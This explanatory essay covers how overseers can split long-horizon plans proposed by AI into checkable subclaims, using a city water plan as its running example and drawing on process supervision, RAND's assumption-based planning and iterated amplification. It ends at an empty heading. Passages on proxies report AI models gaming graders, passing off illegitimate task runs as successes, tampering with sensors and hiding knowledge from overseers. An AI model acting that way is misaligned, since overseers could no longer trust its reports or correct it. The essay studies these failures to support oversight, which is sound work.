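# Decomposing long-horizon plans into verifiable near-term subclaims

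## Why long-horizon plans are hard to supervise

A long-horizon plan is one whose success nobody can observe until months or years after it is approved. Vaccination programmes, pension reforms and most research agendas are examples. People have always had to decide on such plans before seeing the results, so they have relied on the planner's track record and on arguments about the plan's parts. AI systems now draw up plans too, but they mostly lack a track record, since a system may be less than a year old. It may also know far more about the subject than the person who has to approve its plan.

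That person is the overseer, or judge, who must decide whether to accept a plan or a claim about it. The overseer can also be a weaker trusted system. One way to help an overseer is to break the claim that the plan is good into the smaller claims it depends on, called subclaims, which may be broken down again. A subclaim that nobody breaks down further is a leaf claim, and someone must either check it directly or take it on trust. The hope is that an overseer who could never judge the whole plan can judge its leaf claims, and that some reliable procedure can combine those judgments into a verdict on the plan.

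In a hypothetical case, a city needs 100 units of water a day. Groundwater plant A supplies 70 units, river plant B supplies 80, and a contract with a neighbouring county supplies 50. An AI proposes closing plant A, relying on plant B and the contract, and spending the savings on pipes over ten years.

### Feedback that comes after the decision

Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the latest estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems: frontier models can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines METR's usual measure as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. These figures come from benchmarks. For real work inside Google and OpenAI, the commentator Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of tasks that models complete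 80% of the time at minutes. Both figures measure human labour, not how long a plan's results take to appear. A consultant, or perhaps an AI, might write a ten-year water plan in a week, but the city would still wait ten years to learn whether the plan was any good.

The wait for results matters because they are the easiest way to judge a planner. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems, a system makes an attempt and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to understand why an attempt worked, but the scores must come quickly and in large numbers, and they must track what people want.

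A city's ten-year plan can be scored on its final outcome only once, after the decade is over. By then the city has spent the money, and its engineers have probably stopped using the system that proposed the plan. A single result also provides little to learn from. A program that learns Go can play many games from the same starting position, but a city carries out one plan and never sees what would have happened under the plan it turned down. If things go well, the planner may have been skilful or merely lucky. Running a thousand such plans side by side would give better data, but no one has a thousand similar cities.

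In a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote that gathering outcome data for multi-decade forecasting, policy and institutional planning is "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

AI seems to have improved most where feedback is readily available. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, because software can check the answers in both fields. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and long-horizon plans usually have both problems. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.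 In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task involves a long wait, so the results are better evidence about ill-defined success than about delay.

### When the score becomes the target

Someone who cannot wait for the true result can train a system on a proxy that arrives sooner, such as a reviewer's rating or a forecast of the savings. But a proxy measures whether things seem good, and the system improves at whatever the proxy measures. Ought's essay argues that developers use proxies because nobody knows how to write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", and that these proxies do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems grow more capable, more effort goes into raising the proxy. The essay concludes that if tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution raises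 the proxy with less effort than honest work does, a system will eventually do that.

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun treated this as mostly a problem for later, because AI systems were not yet good at gaming the measures people set for them. That assessment is now out of date. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. One source is a writer's impression and the other is a third party's account of METR's findings, so neither should carry much weight alone, but they point the same way. METR's reviewers could also examine a finished task to see how the system had got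 its score, whereas a decision on a ten-year plan falls due before there is a finished task to examine.

### Judging results and judging steps

Outcome-based supervision means judging or training a system by the results of its actions. Process-based supervision means judging or training it by whether each step looks right to an overseer, without using the step's later results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for process-based supervision and credit most of the thinking behind it to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

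People already trust a good deal of work because of the process behind it. Ought's best-known example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers and astronomers had no results from very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for its deployment. Archaeologists similarly cannot watch anyone make the first stone tools. They date the tools by the layer of sediment around them, and they date the layer by iron-bearing minerals that preserve the earth's magnetic polarity from the time the layer formed.

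The telescope example makes the case for process-based supervision look a little stronger than it is. Engineers understand a module largely because they, or others before them, have seen such modules work or fail. So they still rely on outcome data, but it comes from parts that are small and quick enough to test. A plan for a city or a government may have far fewer such parts.

The essay's example of an AI that advises a firm on trades, product launches and hiring is closer to the plans at issue here. Under outcome-based supervision, the firm trains a neural network on business returns or some other long-term measure, and the network comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. Under process-based supervision, the system imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each decision thoroughly before anyone acts on it. In a mixed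 design, people use foresight to narrow the options, and an opaque predictor of long-term results only chooses among those that already look about equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to be mixtures of some kind.

In realistic cases, the overseer of a long-horizon plan has to make a decision before seeing how the plan turns out, and so can't use hindsight to judge it.

### Reducing a long task to short ones

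Checking the steps of a plan helps only if each step can be judged on its own. Ought describes the fundamental problem as reducing long-horizon tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks", an idea known as factored cognition, which researchers have tried out with both people and language models. "Independently meaningful" is a demanding requirement, because someone must be able to say what a subtask is for and judge whether a system has done it well without first knowing how the rest of the system will use the answer.

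MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, is made of parts that a person may not be able to check individually. One of its three networks turns observations into an internal state, a second predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a third estimates how good a state is and which actions to try. Training adjusts all three together to maximise expected reward and to stay consistent with one another, so the "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. An overseer who studied the second network alone could easily learn nothing from it, even though it looks like a model of the world that a person could inspect and the program plays very well.

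Stuhlmüller and Byun describe how someone could find out whether iron supplements will help or harm them. The person first makes the question precise by specifying the kind of iron, the benefit, and what finding would change the decision, then searches for candidate papers. They check whether each paper addresses the question in people like them, reports a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. They discard the papers that fail and combine the rest into an answer. If no papers remain, they relax the question and start again. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this is far from a great process, but a stranger could check a leaf claim such as "this paper reports a randomised trial" in a minute, without knowing how the person's health turns out.

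Once a long task is split into short tasks, people can demonstrate each one and give feedback on it the same day. A system can also do the splitting instead of a human designer, since deciding how to divide a task is itself a subtask.

Stuhlmüller and Byun draw two conclusions from this. The first is that if developers can train systems only on outcomes, AI will improve quickly at tasks where outcome data is easy to get and lag where societies most need help with foresight. Such data is easy to get for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations and developing new toxic molecules. It is scarce for predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, for AI policy and for AI safety research. Short tasks with quick human feedback could narrow the gap. The second conclusion is that a system gains nothing by falsifying later results if nobody rewards it for them.

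According to the argument about abilities, the benefits follow if people can reliably reduce long tasks to short ones, but the essay gives no general reason to think that they can. Its worked example, a literature review, is also an easy case, because the parts concern papers that already exist. The essay lists multi-decade forecasting first among the tasks the method should help with, but never carries out the reduction for a forecast.

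Process-based supervision also leaves some incentive for gaming. A system that learns from an overseer's approval has no reason to tamper with results ten years out, but it does have a reason to make weak steps look strong. Stuhlmüller and Byun call process-based supervision "safety by construction", but this holds only if people understand what each component does and why it does it well. They accept that this condition is harder to meet when a model can hide extensive knowledge from its overseers.

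### The pull of end-to-end training

Even if the reduction works, Ought's essay gives reasons to doubt that it will last. End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system at once to improve one overall measure. Training a system with a sensible division of labour this way will nearly always improve that measure, but the parts drift from their original roles, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. There is precedent in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced the structured systems that came first. By 2022, the structured versions were much worse on standard benchmarks.

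Stuhlmüller and Byun sketch a defence in which any proposed change to a mature process-based system would come with reasons, and a separate evaluator would weigh them. The evaluator would reject a change that raised performance but blurred a component's role. They admit that this works only within individual systems, and only if the distinction between clear and blurred roles is fairly sharp.

One reader of the version that Ought posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, doubted that the people who maintain such a system would install an evaluator like that, given the strong pressure to optimise for the overall measure. The reader thought economics might protect modular systems better. A robot arm built from a general vision network and a general action network may cost less than one trained whole, because many products share the expense of training the parts.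 Another argument in the comments is that maintainers have a selfish reason for caution, since a system tuned only to an overall measure may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training. Both arguments are plausible, but neither guarantees parts that an overseer can check, since even a shared vision network is still opaque inside.

End-to-end training needs an overall measure of success that arrives in time to train on, and a ten-year plan does not produce one. This probably does not protect process-based supervision in the cases where overseers need it, because developers can always optimise for a proxy, such as ratings of the plans. A system tuned to win high ratings for its plans will tend to win more approvals than one whose every step is open to inspection. Stuhlmüller and Byun are somewhat reassured that process-based systems need not win outright. They think a world whose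 important systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based tuning, would be in good shape.

Suppose the city's overseer gets the kind of water plan Ought hoped for, supported by separate pieces that are each meaningful on their own and small enough to examine before the decision. The overseer still has to decide what to do if one of the leaf claims is itself a forecast about the next ten years, or if the plan as a whole is unsound even though every part of it is sound.

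## Turning a plan into claims that can be checked

Splitting a plan into claims starts with one sentence that states what it would mean for the plan to be good. For the water plan, that sentence could be "If the city closes plant A, then plant B and the county contract will supply at least 100 units a day for ten years, and residents will benefit more from spending the savings on new pipes than from keeping plant A open." This is clumsier than "closing plant A is a sensible reform", but an overseer can divide it into smaller claims because it names a quantity, a period and an alternative.

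The first half is about water. It depends on how much B can supply, how much the county will supply and how much the city will use. The claim about B divides into what B supplies today and whether it will keep doing so. An engineer can read today's output off a meter, so that claim needs no further division. B's future output depends on its pumps, which engineers can run at full load next month, and on the river, which a severe drought could lower. The claim about drought isn't divided further either, but only because nobody knows of a smaller claim that a measurement this year would settle. The second half is about money. Part of it can be checked in the city's accounts, and part depends on what residents ought to want.

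| Kind of claim | Example from the water plan | Who can check it | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Plant B's meters show 80 units a day | An engineer with access to the logs | Now | A few hours |
| Inference | 80 and 50 make 130, which is more than the 100 the city needs | Anyone | Now | Minutes |
| Near-term prediction | B will hold 80 units through a three-day load test | Plant engineers, with an outside observer | Next month | Overtime, power and a month's delay |
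| Long-run forecast | No severe drought will occur within ten years | Nobody before the decision, though a hydrologist can estimate the odds | In ten years | Weeks of a specialist's time for the estimate |
| Value judgment | Better pipes are worth a somewhat higher risk of rationing | The council, answering to residents | Before the vote | Public meetings and argument |
| Sufficiency claim | If all the other claims are true, the plan is good | Someone who knows the whole water system, preferably not the planner | Before the vote, but never completely | Open-ended |

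The wording of a claim doesn't reliably show what kind of claim it is. "The river carries enough water for plant B" is in the present tense, so a hurried reader may treat it as a fact, but the plan needs it to stay true for ten years. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) give a similar example in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report by the research institute RAND for the United States Army. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but they class it as a judgment because analysts could measure the number only indirectly.

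The drought claim is a residual forecast, a leaf claim about the future that no check available before the decision can settle. The claim about B's performance under load is also a prediction, and the only relevant difference is that the overseer has time to wait for the load test. If the council had to vote this week, this claim would be a residual forecast too.

Value judgments are easy to pass off as inferences. For example, deciding whether "the savings justify the closure" requires weighing leaking pipes against a risk of rationing, and an engineer has no more authority to do that than any other resident. The engineer might well approve the claim anyway, because it sounds like arithmetic.

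### The claim that the rest are enough

Even if every claim in the first five rows is true, the city could still run short of water, because none of those claims is about the mains. The main from plant B might be too narrow to carry B's output to the districts that plant A now serves. In that case, the false claim would be the last one, the sufficiency claim that the subclaims, if all true, establish the conclusion.

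Planners leave out the sufficiency claim more easily than any other. Each of the other claims has a specific subject, so there is an obvious person to ask, such as the engineer about the meters or a lawyer about the contract, but nobody's job covers sufficiency. A list of true and relevant statements also feels like an argument already, and a reviewer who checks each item finds nothing to dispute because the fault is in something missing from the list.

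Splitting the plan further doesn't solve the problem. The planner can add "the mains can carry B's output", but then someone has to claim that the longer list is enough. An overseer can try to describe a situation in which every subclaim is true and the plan still fails. Each such situation points to a missing subclaim. If several people who know the system try hard and find none, that is decent evidence that the list is sufficient, but it isn't proof, and an AI planner may know about a narrow main that they don't.

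The Army's experience suggests that a plan's unstated assumptions are often the ones that matter. When Dewar and colleagues (1993) examined a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and its drafters agreed that it rested on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important to the doctrine. One was that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. The drafters had relied on this throughout without discussing what to do if it was false.

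### Finding the assumptions that carry the load

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning, which starts from a finished plan and works back to the assumptions it rests on. The Army was trying to look up to 30 years ahead, and Dewar and colleagues thought extrapolating trends was a bad guide over that period.

Planners first list the assumptions, meaning assertions about the future that underlie the plan, and pick out the important ones. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes to the plan. Under this odd definition, the presence of allies was not an "important" assumption for the Army, even though it had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside them, because its doctrine would not have changed if it had to fight alone. In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar switched to the clearer term "load-bearing".

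Negating the water plan's assumptions shows how far each source can fall short before the plan fails. If B's output fell from 80 units to 60, the city would still have 110 and the plan would work. The plan needs only 50 units from B if the county delivers its 50, and only 20 from the county if B delivers its 80. So the overseer can spend less effort checking whether B's true capacity is 80 or 76, and more checking whether anything could put B out of service.

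The second step is to find which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues warn that experts asked to list what could happen tend to predict what will happen instead. To counter this, they asked 16 Army and RAND experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and working out the Army's role by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions the experts chose showed which changes they thought would matter.

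The remaining steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability, such as a river level below a set mark two springs in a row. It can serve as early evidence about a distant result. A shaping action tries to control whether the assumption holds. The city can't control the weather, but it can write a penalty for non-delivery into the county contract. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, such as mothballing plant A instead of demolishing it. In Dewar's example, someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car can repair the car (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (hedging).

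Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for when to act. The planner can wait for a warning if it will come early enough for an action to take effect, but should consider acting now if it will come too late. If no warning will come, the planner can wait only if the action would still work quickly enough after the assumption has failed. Suppose a city can tell from a low river that a shortage is six months away. It can wait for that warning before restarting a mothballed plant, which takes engineers three months, but not before starting on a replacement plant that takes four years to build.

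Mothballing plant A makes the plan depend less on the drought forecast, which is still just as hard to check. The plan now depends more on the claim that engineers can restart the plant in three months, which they could test. Hedging won't always be possible or affordable, and some plans will still depend on a forecast that nobody can check.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that a planning method's worth can't be proved in the short term, so they ask only whether planners find it useful. Dewar writes in his book that a typical application finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and he lists a large water district among the users. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to think about downturns, but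 the market fell before the company had fully done so.

The method has two limits that matter for an overseer. First, it needs a plan whose writers have already made hard choices. When RAND tried it on an Army wish list drawn up without regard to cost, it found only very general assumptions, because the list provided for nearly every future. An overseer should therefore ask for the costed version of a plan before looking for its assumptions. Second, planners using the method consider failed assumptions one at a time. Twenty assumptions can fail in more than a million combinations, so Dewar and colleagues treat studying combinations as an exception, and planners may miss steps that fail together.

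Safety engineers use a related technique called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and railways may have to present one. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it, and test reports and other evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these trees, lets the author add a "strategy" between a claim and its subclaims to explain how the claim was divided, and attach a justification for that strategy.

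Unlike RAND's method, this gives the sufficiency claim a place at every branching. It also breaks one large sufficiency claim into many small ones. A reviewer can judge whether "pumps, river and mains" covers everything that B's deliveries depend on much more easily than whether 30 leaf claims make the whole plan good. But an author can simply write "these cover all the hazards" in the box, so the notation helps only if someone challenges what is written there.

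A tree mainly shows why a system is safe enough under current conditions, while RAND's method is used to identify what might change and plan for it. An overseer can use a tree to show how the water plan's claims fit together, then add signposts and hedges for the leaf claims that are load-bearing and vulnerable.

### Putting the probabilities back together

Suppose the overseer has examined five subclaims and is 95% confident in each. If the claims are statistically independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. For twenty such claims, it is about 0.36. So even if every claim in a plan looks safe, the plan may still be more likely than not to contain a false one.

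The subclaims of a single plan are rarely independent. Probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to one another (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), so unless we assume independence, the subclaims' individual probabilities give only a range for the probability that all of them are true.

The top of the range is easy to find. All the claims cannot be true more often than the least probable of them is true, so with every claim at 0.95 the joint probability is at most 0.95. For the bottom, take the chance that each claim is false and add these chances up. The sum is at least as large as the chance that some claim is false, because it counts any case in which two claims fail more than once. Writing *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for the probabilities of the *n* claims:

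1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Five claims, each with probability 0.95, give 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, so their joint probability lies between 0.75 and 0.95. Twenty such claims give 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, so their joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

The joint probability can be as low as 0 if no two claims are ever false together, because the twenty separate 5% chances of failure then cover every case. It can be as high as 95% if all twenty claims fail in the same 5% of cases, for example because they all rest on one hydrological model that is either right or wrong. Claims that fail together therefore make it more likely that the whole plan succeeds, but they also mean that if one claim fails, the others fail with it.

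With a few claims that are each very probable, the probability that all of them are true can vary only within a narrow range. An overseer who wants at least a 90% chance that twenty claims are all true, whatever the dependence between them, needs each to have a probability of 0.995. If the overseer could establish that the claims were independent, each would need a probability of 0.9947, so studying the correlations helps very little here. It is harder to tell a claim that deserves 99.5% from one that deserves 95%, and few people can do that by reading a plan.

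The sufficiency claim belongs in the calculation too. If the plan would succeed 90% of the time when all five subclaims are true, the chance that the subclaims are true and the plan succeeds is 0.9 × 0.77, or about 0.70. But that isn't yet the chance that the plan succeeds, because a plan may succeed even though one of its subclaims is false:

P(success) = P(success, all true) + P(success, some false)

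### When a plan is not a chain

People who multiply probabilities often forget the second term. This is one form of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes his criticism of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to a little under 2%.

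Multiplying is legitimate if each factor is the right one. For three stages the exact rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Yudkowsky objected that Silver had estimated the later factors without assuming that Trump had already passed the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the sixth factor should be well above 50%. If the six factors were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, their product would be about 13%. Trump won the nomination, but this alone is weak evidence of which figure was better, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

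*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why such calculations persuade people. Readers tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, so someone who wants an event to look unlikely can divide it into many stages and set the probability of each slightly too low. Multiplying these plausible-looking estimates then gives a tiny probability for the whole event.

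The other form of the error is to treat alternatives as requirements. Suppose the city mothballs plant A, and that plant B, the contract and a restarted plant A each have an independent 0.9 probability of delivering when needed. Treating all three as required and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.73. But any two of them supply at least 100 units (150 from A and B, 120 from A and the contract, and 130 from B and the contract), and the probability that at least two deliver is 0.97. A cautious council would reject the plan at 0.73 but might accept it at 0.97.

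Shared causes of failure make a plan that relies on backups less likely to succeed, although they help a plan that needs all its parts. If B and the county draw on the same river and always fail together, the chance of an adequate supply falls from 0.97 to 0.90, because A's 70 units are not enough by themselves.

The Forum post describes the reverse of this fallacy. Someone who wants a plan to look dangerous can list ten ways it could fail and give each a modest 10% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If each deserved only 2%, it would be 18%. For any list, the overseer therefore has to ask whether the plan needs every item or only some of them, and whether the author has rounded every figure in the same direction. Van Gelder also mentions an alleged tendency to make the simpler mistake of not multiplying at all when the events do form an independent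 chain.

### How the description changes the estimate

So far the overseer's probabilities have been fixed numbers waiting for someone to combine them. In practice, splitting a claim also changes the numbers people give. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. On their account, a person who compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A judges the probability of H to be

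s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, generally increases its support. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two phrases cover the same deaths.

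People might take the list as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. Nobody could think that digit was a hint, but the average estimates still added up to more than 100%.

For the water plan, suppose "the plan works" has a support of 80 in an overseer's mind and "the plan fails" has 20, so the judged chance of failure is 20%. A critic then replaces "the plan fails" with "the river runs low, the county defaults, the pumps break or something else goes wrong", and the support for failure rises to 35. The judged chance of failure becomes 35 out of 115, or about 30%, though the overseer has learned nothing new about the river, the county or the pumps. A planner who described several ways of succeeding but didn't break down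 failure would lower the judged chance of failure instead.

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found that physicians who read short clinical cases gave too little weight to possibilities the question left unspecified. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers assign higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in more detail.

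Whoever writes the split can therefore change the overseer's estimate without saying anything false. One precaution is to describe success and failure in equal detail. Another is to ask for frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar cities would run short, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking had a smaller effect when people judged frequencies. Sometimes, though, unpacking raises an estimate for good reason. An overseer who had forgotten that the county might default should become more worried after reading the list.

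Support theory concerns lists of alternatives, any one of which would make the claim true. A different problem arises when a plan needs all its subclaims to be true. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper showed that people often judge a detailed combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it, though it can't be. Each requirement added to a plan makes it less likely to go exactly as described, but the added detail can make the plan easier to believe.

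### When splitting improves an estimate

Some leaf claims are quantities, such as the cost of the new pipes, and experiments have compared direct estimates of quantities with estimates built from parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions with known answers. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The other half estimated the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour, and the researchers calculated the answer from these estimates.

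The split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. Splitting helped most on the questions people knew least about. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting made almost no difference to answers about the number of families in the country, which people could already estimate well.

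Later work was less encouraging. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) argued that splitting an estimate into parts should help only when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. If someone estimates both the length of pipe and the price per kilometre 20% too high, the estimated total cost is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The researchers gave 280 people ten questions, six with answers in the millions or more and four with answers of about 4,000 or less. They scored each answer by how many times too large or too small it was, with 1 being perfect.

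| Question | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting a question into parts improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. It made three of the four estimates of small numbers worse. The questions about immigrants and bank failures had small answers, but the split versions required participants to estimate a very large number, the population of the United States, and many got it wrong. In a real plan, someone can look the population up. An overseer should replace any estimate of a present fact with the recorded figure.

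Splitting can also expose an absurd number. As originally printed, the 1975 article misstated the number of postcards that schools sent to a Philadelphia radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers repeated the figure without question. Dividing it by a metropolitan population of about five million would have exposed the misprint, since it gives an average of more than 13,000 handwritten cards per resident.

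These results only partly apply to plans. The participants were estimating quantities that already existed, they combined the parts only by multiplying, and researchers had written the splits for them. In a test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who devised their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who were given one, though the difference was not significant in such small groups. An overseer may therefore do better with a split that someone else has prepared, but if the AI planner prepared it, the overseer also inherits any omissions.

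People were overconfident with either method. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% did. With the split questions, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Splitting reduced overconfidence a little, but the arithmetic for combining subclaims only works if claims given 95% confidence are true about 95% of the time, and these participants' confidence was much less accurate than that.

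MacGregor and Armstrong suggest deciding whether to split an uncertain quantity by asking several people to estimate both the whole and its parts, and keeping it whole if their estimates of the whole vary less than their estimates of the parts. The test is rough, because people can agree and still be wrong, but it gives the overseer a reason to stop splitting. If several hydrologists agree fairly closely on how low the river would fall in a severe drought, but disagree widely about the rainfall, evaporation and upstream pumping that determine it, the overseer should probably not split the river estimate into those parts.

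## Amplification: judging a plan by answering smaller questions

An overseer who has split a plan into subclaims still has to judge them, and some will be too hard for one person. Amplification means answering a hard question by having assistants answer smaller questions and combining their answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a way of training AI systems called iterated amplification. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where each new result takes about ten years.

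### The algorithm

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. Each round has four steps:

1. H receives a question and puts a subquestion to X. After reading the answer, H asks another, up to a fixed number.
2. H combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train X to give, unaided, the answer that H reached with X's help.
4. H starts again with the improved X as a helper.

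*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

At first X answers at random, so H has to answer without useful help. X soon learns to copy the easy answers that H can give alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. Each round in effect adds a level to a tree of questions. If H asks three subquestions every time, a tree ten levels deep has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, though H never has to see most of them.

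H's time is limited, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. That model then produces the training data for X. The only standard for a good answer comes from how H combines the answers to subquestions, which includes H's value judgments, such as how much risk of rationing is acceptable.

### Should the city close plant A?

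Suppose H has to answer this question and gives four copies of X one subquestion each. In the strict version of factored cognition, each copy sees only its own subquestion and the accompanying material.

| Subquestion | What the helper sees | What the helper does not see | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much water can plant B supply? | B's meter logs | Drawings of the mains between B and the districts that A serves | 80 units a day |
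| How much must the county deliver? | The main text of the contract | A schedule that lets the county cut deliveries in a drought | 50 units a day |
| How much does the city need? | Ten years of consumption records | An application to build a large factory | 100 units a day |
| What would new pipes do for residents? | Leak reports and repair costs | What residents think of rationing | Fewer leaks and lower bills |

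H sees that B and the county can cover the city's needs, decides the pipes are worth having, and answers yes. Every helper has answered its question correctly from the material it had, but the city may still run short of water.

H could have asked a fifth question, such as "What could stop this water from reaching the districts that A serves?", and a helper would then have looked at the drawings. But H has to think of asking it, which is about as hard as noticing that the sufficiency claim is weak. H can also delegate part of this. In the transit example, one of the three main subquestions is a search for risks and possible problems with each design. But a helper can search properly only if it sees much of the plan, and the more each helper has to see, the less H gains from splitting the plan up.

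Helpers can also split their own questions. The helper reading the contract might ask another copy whether any schedule limits deliveries. Christiano and colleagues point out that the split need not be efficient, because the method works as long as the subanswers help at all. Their split of the transit question goes down several levels but still contains questions such as how many people will use the system, which a helper is supposed to answer by extrapolating from current use.

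An overseer who runs the whole tree for a decision can read any branch, but training discards the tree, so the trained X gives only an answer. Christiano and colleagues expect X to reach its answers without working through the tree. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But losing the tree is a serious drawback for someone who has to approve a plan, because they can't check the smaller answers that would support X's judgment.

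### Experiments with programs and people

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems, with a short program in place of H. One problem was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and another was to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find an item's position after 2*k* repetitions, the program asked for its position after *k*, then asked where an item starting from that position would be after *k* more.

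X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. The program had to demonstrate how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can work when someone already knows a good way to split the question. The researchers say these experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

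Ought studied that question with human volunteers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a trial in late 2018 in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen it. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

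An organiser thought the trial showed little about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the poor results. A participant told John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem alone.

Ought (2020) got a better result when people only had to check arguments. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, and each saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. Judgments of claims without arguments were no better than chance. With one or two levels of supporting claims, the method distinguished true claims from false ones better than chance, because participants noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Checking arguments is closer to an overseer's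 job than programming is, but the arguments were short and Ought warned of limitations in its method.

### Experiments with language models

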